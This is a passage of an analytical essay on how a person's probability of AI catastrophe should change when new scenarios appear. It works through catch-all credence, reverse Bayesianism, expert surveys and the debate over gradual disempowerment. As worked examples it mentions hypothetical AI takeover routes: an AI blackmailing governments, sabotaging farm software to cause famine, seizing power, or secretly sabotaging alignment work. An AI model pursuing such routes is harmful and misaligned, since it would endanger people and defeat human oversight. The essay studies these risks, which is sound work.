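Suppose first that the person sees no reason to change the share, so that *q′* = *q*. Subtracting the old total from the new one gives

*w* − *qw* = *w*(1 − *q*).

The total rises unless *q* is 1, which is the doctor's case. For the total to stay where it was, the share has to fall to

*q′* = (*qc* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

In the worked example, N is 12%, *c* is 10%, *q* is 0.4 and *w* is 3%. The old total is 12% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. If the share stays at 0.4, the new total is 12% + 3% + 0.4 × 7% = 17.8%. To keep the total at 16%, the share must fall to (4 − 3)/(10 − 3), which is one seventh, or about 0.14. The table adds two other possible shares.

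| Catastrophic share of the remaining catch-all | Unnamed catastrophe | Unnamed survival | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7% | **15%** |
| 0.14 | 1% | 6% | **16%** |
| 0.40 | 2.8% | 4.2% | **17.8%** |
| 0.57 | 4% | 3% | **19%** |

When the share stays at 0.4, the new scenario takes 1.2 points from unnamed catastrophe and 1.8 from unnamed survival. The person had set aside 10 points for futures they couldn't picture and had guessed that 40% of these were bad. The new scenario accounts for 3 of those points, all bad. If they still think 40% of the remaining 7 are bad, they now assign 5.8 of the original 10 points to catastrophe, up from 4.

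Whether the share should fall depends on what the original 4 points meant. For people who had expected a disaster roughly like the farm-software scenario, the 4 points already included it, so what remains of the catch-all is less dangerous than before. For others, 40% was only a rough guess about possibilities they hadn't identified. Describing one of those possibilities gives them little reason to think the rest are less dangerous, so they should accept a rise in their total risk estimate.

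A fixed share has consequences that a person might not want, however. Suppose someone describes a new way for things to go well, and the person takes 3 points for it from the catch-all. With the share still at 0.4, the total is 12% + 0.4 × 7% = 14.8%, a fall of 1.2 points. If descriptions of new futures came at random, 40% of them would be catastrophes and 60% survival, and the expected change in the total would be

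0.4 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.

But if writers look only for disasters, each one they find will raise the total by the same rule. Because the person can foresee that their estimate will rise whatever the writers find, they should either raise it now or let the share fall with each new scenario.

Credence from the general catch-all can raise the total to at most N + *c*, which is 22% in the example. Three new scenarios at 3% each, with the share fixed, would bring the total to 21.4% and leave one percentage point in the catch-all. To give a fourth scenario 3%, the person would then have to take credence from something they had already named. If the first scenario deserved more than 4%, the total would have to rise even if the person moved all their credence in unnamed catastrophe to it.

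These calculations require both *c* and *q*, not just their product. Unnamed catastrophe has a credence of 4% if the catch-all is 10% and two fifths of it is catastrophic, or if the catch-all is 40% and a tenth of it is catastrophic. If the catastrophic share stays fixed, moving 3 points from the catch-all to a newly described catastrophe raises the total risk by 1.8 points in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The second person gave undescribed outcomes more credence but expected most of them to be harmless, so a specific disaster is more of a surprise.

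### Estimates that have already counted the unknown

People who say that a new scenario is "already priced in" are making a claim about how they reached their old estimate. Sometimes the claim is plainly true. For example, a forecaster might estimate a country's chance of regime change next year by taking the base rate from similar countries and adjusting it for local conditions. Then an earthquake throws the country into chaos and the government falls. The forecaster had never thought of natural disasters as a cause, but some of the regime changes counted in the base rate had followed natural disasters, so the estimate already allowed for them.

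To use invented numbers, suppose the regime changed in 5 out of 100 comparable cases, and one of the five changes followed an earthquake. A forecaster who uses the base rate estimates 5%. A second forecaster adds up the causes they can think of, with 2% for a coup, 1% for an uprising and 1% for a disputed election, and gets 4%. If somebody then mentions earthquakes, the second forecaster has a good reason to raise the total, because it left them out. The first has no reason to change the estimate, since the base rate already includes the change that followed an earthquake.

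Romanovskiy describes another case in which nobody needs to list what the catch-all contains. The hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, and her test has come out positive. The catch-all is that she isn't pregnant, and the probability of a positive test in that case is the test's false positive rate. This rate already covers all the ways in which she might not be pregnant.

AI catastrophe has no such record, since none has happened. A top-down estimate of P(doom) therefore has to rest on a comparison with something else or on a general argument. A person might reason that companies will build systems far more capable than people, that such systems will probably have goals of their own, and that the less capable side usually loses a conflict. This argument doesn't mention viruses or harvesters. If the person gets 16% from it and the routes they can name add up to 12%, the remaining 4% belongs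 to the catch-all. They can get this number without describing any of the scenarios in the catch-all, but it is only as reliable as the argument behind the 16%.

A sum over a list like Smith's includes no such reserve. One way to tell the two kinds of estimate apart is to imagine that you had never heard of a familiar danger, such as engineered pandemics. If your total would have been lower by the probability you now give to pandemics, you reached it by addition, and a new scenario may well add to it. If your total would have been the same, because you would still have argued that a hostile AI could find some way to cause a catastrophe, then a new scenario is probably part of what you had already counted.

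Most estimates are a mixture, and it is often unclear how far they allow for possibilities the person had never considered. Even the forecaster's base rate can stop fully covering such possibilities once it is adjusted. Suppose the forecaster halves the 5% because the army is loyal and the president is popular. Those facts make a coup or an uprising less likely, but they don't prevent earthquakes, and the forecaster has unknowingly halved the part of the figure that came from earthquakes too. In the same way, a person might start at 30% because of a general argument about AI, then drop to 16% after reading that laboratories now screen orders for dangerous DNA. That cut lowers the probability of every route to catastrophe, including those nobody has described, although the screening bears on only one.

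Anyone can also claim, after a scenario is described, that their estimate already included it. The claim means more if they wrote down beforehand how much probability they had set aside for undescribed catastrophes, because other people can then check whether the new scenarios still fit within that amount.

### How much researchers set aside for "other"

In August 2020, three researchers asked people in AI safety and governance to do something close to this. They invited 135 researchers at leading organisations, and 75 replied. Each respondent was to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among five scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". The five were:

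- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the goals people care about.
- Developments in AI lead to a devastating war between humans.
- Somebody misuses AI on purpose.

The third scenario requires only that people permanently lose some of their influence over the future, which is a lower bar than the one for catastrophe in the worked example.

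The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". The similarity among the named scenarios may be partly an effect of the answer format. Respondents disagreed widely, and at least one gave 70% or more to each option. They also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

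Savage thought that "something else" was usually very improbable. These researchers, on average, gave "other scenarios" a quarter of the probability of catastrophe, which happens to match the share for unnamed catastrophe in the worked example (4 points out of 16). But the 25% covers some routes that respondents could have named as well as any that they couldn't. Some respondents wrote in to describe the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had never been written up publicly, but the respondents had already thought of them.

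The survey also can't show whether new scenarios raise the total. Its percentages had to sum to 100, so any share given to a newer scenario had to come from the others. In the worked example, named catastrophe starts with 12 of the 16 points, or 75%. If a new scenario raises the total to 17.8%, the older named routes still have their 12 points, but their share falls to 67%. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they now gave the hostile-AI scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. They may have come to think it less likely, or that other disasters would probably happen first.

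Barak, a computer scientist, published a more recent list in July 2026. It covers outcomes that are very bad for the United States or for humanity, many of which fall short of catastrophe in the sense used here. He names four families of scenario, which can overlap: people misuse AI to do enormous damage, AI systems escape human control, a few people use AI to seize power, and authoritarian countries gain the upper hand over democracies. He calls his fifth category the "hot mess" and describes it as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". He guesses that if the arrival of AGI turns out badly, it will be in this way.

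Much of what Barak puts in the hot mess is familiar, even though the phrase "none of the above" makes it sound like a catch-all. He compares it to the outbreak of the First World War, which nobody had planned as a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for widespread job losses, and a backlash slows the building of data centres. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack, and the American government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China begins a secret programme of its own. Finally, one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Someone has already listed each of these steps as a worry, and none of the steps before the strike would be a catastrophe by itself.

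Someone who estimates total risk by adding up separate routes to catastrophe can miss this kind of future even if their list of dangers is complete. They ask how likely each danger is to cause a catastrophe, and they assign almost no probability to a backlash or a small terrorist attack because it would take several of these together to do the damage. Barak's story gives them reason to raise their total. Someone who had reserved credence for bad combinations of familiar troubles has already counted the story, at least in part. Once someone has read it, it no longer belongs to the unnamed part of their catch-all.

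Barak gives no numbers, and a survey from February 2026 doesn't supply them. Leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety were asked for the probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100, from any cause. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Respondents were also asked which kinds of risk deserved more resources, but not how they divided their probability among routes or how much they kept for routes nobody had described.

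A few respondents explained their reasoning, though. One expected competition to lead to superintelligence and couldn't see how people would keep control of something so much more capable than themselves. Another thought extinction fairly hard to bring about, and put most of their probability on the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. A new scenario in which an AI seizes power should probably leave the first person's estimate unchanged, but the second person may never have included that possibility in theirs.

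## Reverse Bayesianism: what keeping the old ratios does to the total

Someone who has reserved no credence for undescribed futures must take the credence for a new scenario from possibilities they already recognised. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed reducing the credence in each of these by the same proportion.

### Keeping the ratios

Let P stand for a person's credences before they think of the new possibility, and P⁺ for their credences afterwards. If E and F are any two old possibilities with credences above zero, the rule is

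P⁺(E) / P⁺(F) = P(E) / P(F).

Suppose you have credence 3/12 that your friend Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. Then you realise that she might be a leftist. The rule doesn't determine how much credence to give this new possibility. But if you give it 1/4, the other three credences must add up to 3/4 and keep their old ratio of 3 to 2 to 7, so they become 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16.

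Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because it runs conditionalisation backwards. When you rule out a possibility, you conditionalise by dividing its credence among the others in proportion to what they already had. Reverse Bayesianism takes credence for a new possibility from the existing ones in the same proportions. If you later learn that Jan isn't a leftist, conditionalising takes you back to exactly 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12.

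The reason for keeping the old ratios is that merely thinking of leftists gives you no evidence about whether Jan is a liberal rather than a conservative. A follow-up paper, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø 2020), expresses the same idea in terms of choices. Suppose you would rather have a bet that pays £10 if Jan is a conservative than one that pays £10 if she is a liberal. Neither pays anything if she is a leftist, so becoming aware of that possibility gives you no reason to switch. Someone whose preferences between such bets never reverse when they become aware of a new possibility must keep the old ratios.

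### Why the rule gives two answers

Suppose a person's total is *p*, and a new catastrophic scenario lies outside everything on their list, so that their awareness grows by expansion. They give it a credence of *d*. The old possibilities now share 1 − *d*, and because their ratios stay the same, each of them shrinks by the factor 1 − *d*. The older routes to catastrophe end up with (1 − *d*)*p* between them, and the new total is

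*d* + (1 − *d*)*p* = *p* + *d*(1 − *p*).

The total has risen by *d*(1 − *p*), the part of the new scenario's credence that came from survival. The rest, *dp*, came from older catastrophes and leaves the total unchanged. With *d* at 3%, someone who started at 10% goes up by 2.7 points, and someone who started at 90% goes up by only 0.3.

Suppose instead that the person's list has just two entries, "catastrophe" and "survival", so that the new scenario refines the first. The two entries must keep their ratio and still sum to 100%, so each keeps the credence it had. The new scenario gets all its credence from within "catastrophe", and the total for catastrophe doesn't change. Piermont (2021) explains in *Unforeseen Evidence* that, in general, the rule preserves the old probabilities themselves under refinement, while under expansion it preserves only the probabilities conditional on the old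 possibilities.

The same person can therefore get either answer, depending on how they write their list. This is true even in the framework of Karni and Vierø, who build the state space from the acts available to a person and the consequences those acts might have. Discovering a new consequence expands the space, and discovering a new act refines it. One of their examples is syphilis, a new consequence of sex that Europeans discovered after reaching the New World. Famine could likewise be a new consequence of letting AI write the farm software, if the person had considered only good and poor harvests. But if the list contained only "catastrophe" and "survival", famine would add no new consequence.

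Steele and Stefánsson apply the rule only to basic propositions, which contain no "not". Otherwise it would have to preserve the ratio between every proposition and its negation, and awareness growth could never change any credence. This restriction lets the total change if a person treats "AI causes a catastrophe" as basic, because "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" is a negation. The total is fixed again if the person also treats "humanity survives" as basic, which means much the same as that negation but contains no "not". Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule depends on which propositions a person takes as basic, because in their model these define what the person is aware of.

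### Estimates with and without a catch-all

The person in the worked example gives 12% to named catastrophe, 78% to named survival and 10% to futures nobody has described. Suppose Nora has read the same scenarios and weighs them in the same ratios, but has never considered that some futures might be missing. She divides all her credence among the named possibilities, which add up to 90% in the worked example, so her total for catastrophe is 12/90, or 13.3%.

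Nora then reads the new scenario and gives it 3%. It lies outside her list, so the rule takes her to

3% + 0.97 × 13.3% = 15.9%.

Each further scenario at 3% multiplies her credence in survival by 0.97 again:

| New scenarios Nora has read | Her total |
|---|---|
| 0 | **13.3%** |
| 1 | **15.9%** |
| 2 | **18.5%** |
| 10 | **36.1%** |
| 28 | **63.1%** |

Nora's total keeps climbing with each new scenario but never reaches 100%. It would reach 100% if she took 3 points from survival every time. After one scenario, her total is almost 16%, which is where the person with a catch-all began. The closeness is a coincidence, and her second scenario takes her past 16%.

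Nora's estimate rises because her 13.3% holds only if events follow a course somebody has described, and each new scenario adds something she had left out. If she read about a new way for things to go well and gave it 3%, the same rule would lower her total to 12.9%, but most of the scenarios she reads will be disasters.

For the person with a catch-all, the new scenario is a part of "unnamed catastrophe". If they keep the ratios among all four of their old cells, their total stays at 16% no matter how many scenarios they read. But the probabilities of the new scenarios can then total at most the 4 percentage points originally assigned to unnamed catastrophe, however plausible the scenarios are.

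The economists came to see Nora's state of mind as a limitation of their model. In it, people can be "myopic", believing at every stage that they are fully aware, although discoveries have surprised them before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) therefore adds a consequence called *x*, meaning "none of the above". In its example, each of two medicines might succeed, fail or have some unforeseen effect. Only four of the nine possible states involve no unforeseen effect.

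In this model, a discovery can decrease a person's unawareness, increase it, or leave it unchanged. When explorers found unsuspected regions of the Earth, fewer remained to be found. But when scientists discovered atoms and the structure of DNA, they also realised how much more there was to learn.

This affects P(doom) too. Suppose the person with a catch-all gives the new scenario 3%, keeps the ratio of 12 to 78 between the older named cells, and still thinks two fifths of undescribed futures are catastrophic. Their total then depends on how large a catch-all they want afterwards:

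| Catch-all afterwards | Older named catastrophe | New scenario | Unnamed catastrophe | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5% | 3% | 1.2% | **16.7%** |
| 7% | 12.0% | 3% | 2.8% | **17.8%** |
| 10% | 11.6% | 3% | 4.0% | **18.6%** |
| 20% | 10.3% | 3% | 8.0% | **21.3%** |

When the catch-all falls to 7%, all of the new scenario's credence comes from it, and the older named possibilities keep their exact credences. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives a similar example in which you draw a ball from an urn, expecting red with probability 1/2, blue with 1/4 and some new colour with 1/4. After you discover that there are green balls, red and blue stay at 1/2 and 1/4, and green gets part of the 1/4 you had given to a new colour. Schipper notes that this is stricter than the original rule, which fixes only the ratio between red and blue. Someone who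 reads about the farm software and concludes that there must be many more such dangers would want a larger catch-all, which would raise the total without changing the ratios.

### Two cases with the same numbers

Mahtani argues that the rule fails for the guest who hears singing in Bob's shower. If the guest gives "landlord" and "Bob" 1/2 each, "a tenant" also gets 1/2. When the guest thinks of a second tenant, the rule keeps "Bob" and "a tenant" equally probable. But if the second tenant might be the singer, "a tenant" must be more probable than "Bob". The guest can obey the rule only by giving zero credence to the second tenant being the singer.

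Restricting the rule to mutually exclusive possibilities doesn't help. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case the guest can think of, so they stay at 1/2 each. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob's probability must also be 1/2, which again leaves nothing for the second tenant.

In an earlier version of their work, Steele and Stefánsson proposed keeping a ratio only when the new possibility is not evidence for one member of the pair over the other. This works for the guest, who still treats the landlord and Bob as equally likely but lowers the credence in each, perhaps to 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the second tenant. The credence that some tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which seems right if there may be two tenants.

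Mahtani then describes a second case. A fair ten-pence coin is about to be tossed, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence is 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in the lion. Then you find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The revised rule treats heads and the lion as it treated the landlord and Bob, so your credence in each falls to make room for Stonehenge. Your credence in heads is now below 1/2, although you know the coin is fair. It should have stayed at 1/2, and all the credence for Stonehenge should have come from the lion.

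The two cases have the same logical structure and starting numbers but require opposite responses. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could get both cases right.

P(doom) estimates can resemble either case. Someone who reached a total by adding up known dangers is like the guest, and can reasonably raise it by *d*(1 − *p*). If they reached the same total from a general argument, they are like the person with the coin, and a new route only divides the total more finely. Both people may report 13.3% and give the same credence to every route they know, so we can't tell from those numbers how either should respond.

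Mahtani thinks the answer depends on the attitude a person already had to the possibility they hadn't consciously considered. Suppose two visitors to a flat have never considered that it might have another tenant. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet one, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Similarly, people deciding how to treat a new AI scenario could ask how surprised they would have been, before reading it, to learn that catastrophe had come by a route like this one.

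### When a new scenario bears on an old one

Steele and Stefánsson also object that a new possibility can be evidence for one old possibility over another. Nineteenth-century physicists had views on whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Learning of Einstein's special relativity changed how likely they thought each answer was. In a more everyday example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to ordinary friendship, and that change is surely not irrational.

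An AI scenario can do the same. Nora's 13.3% might consist of 8.9% for an engineered virus and 4.4% for an AI that blackmails governments until it controls them. She then reads about an AI that causes a famine by sabotaging farm software. She learns no new facts, but she realises that an AI able to stop the harvest could also threaten to stop it. That threat is far more powerful than any she had imagined, so she now thinks blackmail is as likely as the virus.

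| | Before | After, with the old ratios | After, with blackmail raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Blackmail | 4.4% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Famine | – | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Survival | 86.7% | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| **Total** | **13.3%** | **15.9%** | **20.2%** |

Her total rises by 6.9 points, and the rule accounts for only 2.6 of them. Another reader might conclude that an AI able to starve people wouldn't need a virus, and take all 3 of the famine's points from the virus. That reader's total would stay at 13.3%, but they would also have broken the rule, because the virus would have become less likely relative to survival.

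A defender of the rule could answer that "an AI blackmails governments" expresses a different proposition once Nora has thought about farm software, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and Mahtani points out that if every new idea replaced all the old propositions in this way, the rule would have nothing left to apply to.

Another defence is that Nora changes her credences in two steps. She first makes room for the famine while keeping her old ratios, then separately revises her view of blackmail. Steele and Stefánsson reject this, as they did for the filmgoer, because nothing prompts the second step. In the shower case, the first step also assigns zero credence to the second tenant, and conditionalisation could never raise it.

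Steele and Stefánsson accept a narrower claim, that the ratio between two old possibilities should stay the same when the new one is irrelevant to comparing them. To find out whether the famine scenario is irrelevant, Nora has to think through how it would work.

### Pettigrew's verdict

Pettigrew agrees with Mahtani that the rule is wrong, and adds a counterexample. In it, you know nothing about how common different political views are, so you give Jan a 1/3 chance each of being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four views 1/4, because you would have done so had you known about all four from the start. Your credence that Jan is a liberal has then risen from 1/3 to 1/2, while your credence in each of the other two views has fallen to 1/4.

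Giving every named possibility an equal share by default would be a mistake with AI scenarios, because anyone could then raise the total probability of catastrophe by dividing "AI takeover" into ten varieties. Equal shares make sense for someone who knows nothing about the options except what they are, and few people with a P(doom) estimate know that little.

Pettigrew also holds that your old credences guide you only while you still see the world through them, and that a new possibility can make you step back and reconsider them. This tends to happen when you realise that you would now have different credences if you had known about the possibility all along. The effect is usually local, so learning that Jan might be a leftist, for example, gives you no reason to revise your estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

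A betting argument that Pettigrew takes from Shimony shows why Nora, at least, has to change something. Her credences commit her to paying £13.33 for a bet that returns £100 if one of the known dangers brings catastrophe, and £86.67 for a bet that returns £100 if humanity survives. She pays £100 in all and gets £100 back in every case she had thought of. If the farm software fails and everyone starves, she loses it all, so she risks a loss with no chance of a gain. She can remove this flaw by giving the famine some credence, whether or not she keeps the old ratios.

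### New ideas that bring evidence with them

People often become aware of a possibility and receive evidence about it at the same moment. Under Piermont's rule for such cases, extended Bayesianism, you first extend your old credences to cover the new distinctions, without changing any of the old ones, and then conditionalise on the evidence. In the paper's example, a patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. A doctor explains that C comes in two variants, and that the patient's tests rule one of them out. If the patient splits C's probability evenly between the variants and then conditionalises on the test results, the probabilities of A, B and C become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but C is now less likely relative to both.

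Suppose that in the worked example, 20 of the 78 points for named survival belong to futures in which people survive only because they can switch the farm machinery to manual control. The person had never separated these from other good futures. A paper then describes the manual switch and shows that it can't work. Striking out those futures leaves 80 points, of which 16 are catastrophic, so the total rises to 16/80, or 20%. The rise comes entirely from the evidence that the switch can't work, since separating these futures from the others left the total at 16%.

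Extended Bayesianism constrains the total much less when the evidence rules out part of every possibility the person had considered. Suppose they first consider where AI will run when they learn that it will run on millions of ordinary computers. Each old possibility includes some futures that fit this evidence and some that don't, and their old credences don't determine the proportions, so the rule permits almost any total.

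Karni and colleagues consider discoveries that add one possibility and eliminate another. For example, an injured athlete thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month. He then learns that the drug is so addictive that, if he took it, he would certainly miss next month and might never compete again. Never competing again is a possibility he hadn't considered, and his probability of competing next month if he takes the drug drops to zero. The old ratios hold only among the original possibilities that the discovery doesn't eliminate.

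Becoming aware of something can be informative even without separate evidence, because it shows that you had been missing something. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, model people who suspect they are missing something. Some of the worlds they consider possible contain "shadow propositions", placeholders for ideas they can't yet express. When a new idea arrives, it replaces a shadow proposition, and the person discards any world that had too few shadow propositions.

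Suppose the person in the worked example had thought their list of routes was 40% likely to be complete and 60% likely to be incomplete. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it was complete and 20% if it was incomplete, for a total of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. A new scenario shows that the list was incomplete, so they discard the first case and their total rises to 20%. The model doesn't constrain Nora's new total, because she was certain that her list was complete and so had given no credence to finding a scenario missing from it.

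Schipper considers people who are unsure of their own credences. They have several candidate views and act on the one they trust most. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in a view that puts the total probability of catastrophe at 16%, and 10% confidence in a view that puts it at 40%. They then read a scenario that refines "catastrophe". The scenario fits into the 16% view in ten equally plausible ways, which differ in how much credence the scenario gets, so each version receives 9% confidence. It fits into the 40% view in only one way, so that version keeps the full 10%. The person now trusts that version most, so their total jumps from 16% to 40%, even though every version preserves the ratios of the view it came from.

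Schipper offers this both as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a way to extend it to ideas that transform a person's outlook. But the jump occurs only if the person acts on one version and ignores the others. If they averaged over all the versions, their total would be 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 40% = 18.4%, both before and after reading the scenario.

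## Scenarios that reclassify outcomes once counted as survival

A new scenario can raise a person's total credence in catastrophe even if it only refines the possibilities they already had. This happens when it divides a possibility they had counted as survival and one of the parts turns out to be catastrophic. If it divides a possibility they had counted as catastrophe, their total should stay the same, because that total already included every part.

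No part of "humanity survives" can be a catastrophe, but people usually picture a course of events and count it as survival because they assume it ends well. Suppose the person in the worked example gives 50 of their 78 points of named survival to "AI systems do what their developers want, and nobody uses them to seize power". They then realise that people in such a future might still slowly lose all influence over the economy and the government. They can keep their 50% credence in that course of events and move part of it from survival to catastrophe.

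### How much the total rises

Let *p* be the person's total from the routes they had already counted, and let *r* be the probability of the new route given that humanity escapes all the earlier ones. The total rises by

(1 − *p*) × *r*.

In the worked example, *p* is 16%, so humanity escapes the earlier routes with probability 84%. If *r* is 10%, the total rises by 8.4 points to 24.4%. The same scenario adds much less for someone who was already pessimistic:

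| Total before | New total if *r* is 1% | New total if *r* is 10% | New total if *r* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16.8% | 24.4% | 58% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 91% | 95% |

The formula looks like the one for expansion under reverse Bayesianism, but here the older catastrophes give up none of their credence.

*r* is the share of outcomes once counted as survival that the new scenario reclassifies, so it differs from the probability that the new route happens. Suppose the person thinks there is a 30% chance that people will gradually lose their influence this century. In 8 of those 30 percentage points, an AI then seizes power and kills everyone, an outcome the person had already counted as a catastrophe. Only the other 22 points are new, so *r* is 22/84, or about 26%. The total rises from 16% to 38%. Adding all 30 points would give 46%, because it would count the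 8 points twice.

Futures that avoid the earlier routes may also be unusual in ways that affect *r*. If governments prevented an AI takeover by cooperating well, they might handle the next problem well too, which would make *r* smaller. But if there was no takeover because AI turned out to be obedient, people might trust it with more and more decisions, which could make *r* larger.

### Losing influence without a takeover

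*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes such a scenario. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems have always needed people to run. An economy that failed to serve people would have lost its workers and customers. In the US, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

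AI could end this dependence. Companies that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that kept people in charge, and once AI did most of the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. AI would also produce a growing share of the culture that shapes what people want. Each loss would make the others worse. For example, people might try to protect their incomes through politics, but the companies that profit from replacing them could spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuasion. All of this could happen without any AI plotting against people, even if each one did exactly what its developer intended.

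Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but AI makes nearly all the important decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer meet their basic needs. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, co-author David Duvenaud explained how the first could turn into the second. People might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling. Eventually land or energy would become scarce. An acre that supported one family could instead run millions of digital minds, and whoever was in charge might come to see the family as a waste of resources.

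In some scenarios, catastrophe happens even though AI remains obedient. Someone who had counted every future with obedient AI as survival would have to reclassify some of those futures as catastrophes. How many percentage points of probability they should move is disputed.

### The case for adding to the total

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), treats gradual disempowerment as a danger that comes after the others. In his Phase 1, people have to align AI, meaning get it to do what its developers and users want, and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, in which they have to stay in control of a world where AI outcompetes them at almost everything. Mowshowitz says the scenario threatens "worlds that would otherwise have survived those other threats", the worlds that *r* describes. He gives no figure, but he calls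 gradual disempowerment the baseline for worlds that get through Phase 1, so his *r* must be high. His main reason is that people would have to agree to limit how they use AI, which he thinks would be much harder than agreeing to stop developing it.

In 2024, Andrew Critch, who later co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicide, estimated a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and goes extinct as a result. He added another 50% for what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which companies automate mining, construction, freight and other industries until machines can sustain an economy of their own, while farming and healthcare wither. Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to accept this knowingly, and thinks they could be powerful enough to carry it through. Together, his estimates give an 85% chance of extinction by about 2050.

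He could add the two figures because he had defined them so that they don't overlap. When a reader asked about this, Critch explained that any extinction that begins with a loss of control belongs to the 35%, even if automated industry does the killing. The 50% covers only futures that avoid a loss of control. Those futures have a probability of 65%, so the implied value of *r* is

50/65 ≈ 77%.

If someone had counted only loss of control, at 35%, and then accepted this value, their estimate would rise to 85%. The estimate in the worked example would rise from 16% to about 81%. Critch's own estimate did not jump like this, because he had worried for years about dangers that remain after people learn to control individual AI systems. His sum shows how he divided his estimate at one time, not how a new scenario changed it.

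When *r* is this high, reducing the earlier danger lowers the total only slightly. If better safety research cut Critch's 35% to 10% and left *r* at 77%, his total would fall only from 85% to 79%, because most of the futures saved from the first danger would be lost to the second.

The reader who asked about overlap also doubted that industrial dehumanization would kill anyone, because technology good enough to replace all human industry would probably let somebody kill everyone much faster, on purpose or by accident. Critch agreed that a loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction within a decade, but his 50% estimate mostly concerns deaths in the 2040s. If the reader is right, much of that 50% may belong to faster disasters, and the total risk would be hardly any lower.

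Duvenaud's estimate is harder to use. His 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100 covers every route, but a reader could easily take it for the probability of gradual disempowerment, because a summary published with the interview gives the figure just after describing his argument about that scenario. Wiblin had asked him to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, and he gave only a total. He also told 80,000 Hours that the two would probably occur together. People would gradually lose control of the state, perhaps until machines ran much of the army, and then a coup or something similar would quickly take what control they had left. Someone who had already counted such coups can't add the full probability of that future to their total. Without Duvenaud's credence in the sudden routes, nobody can work out his *r*.

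### The case for dividing up existing credence

Tom Davidson, who has studied how people might use AI to stage a coup, thinks gradual disempowerment is mostly a new description of already recognized dangers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he treats it as a useful way to think about two of them, misaligned AI and the concentration of power in a few hands, rather than as an important risk of its own. On this view, most of the credence given to gradual disempowerment should come from credence already given to older catastrophe scenarios.

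Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages too, competition among endless copies might drive their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. People would still have most of the money, so AI would have to make the culture they wanted to buy. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. Davidson accepts that most people might do badly in such a world, because few of them own much capital, but argues that some people would still be in charge.

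He also doubts that AI would stay too well behaved to seize power but not good enough to look after people's interests, as the scenario seems to require. A gradual process takes years, during which companies could set millions of highly capable AI systems to work on fixing this flaw. Reasonably honest systems would probably make progress. If the systems secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of an AI that seeks power.

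Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Suppose these two older dangers make up 10 of the 12 points for named catastrophe in the worked example. The new scenario then adds 1 point, which brings the total to 17% and makes *r* 1/84, or about 1.2%. With Critch's *r* of 77%, the total was 81%.

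Davidson takes one version more seriously, in which AI doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned either. Companies sell AI that flatters its users, people get used to letting AI pursue its own ends, and governments can't verify one another's systems well enough to agree on limits. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. Whether it adds to someone's total risk estimate depends on what they meant by "misaligned AI". If they pictured only an AI that seizes power, their old estimate didn't include this version.

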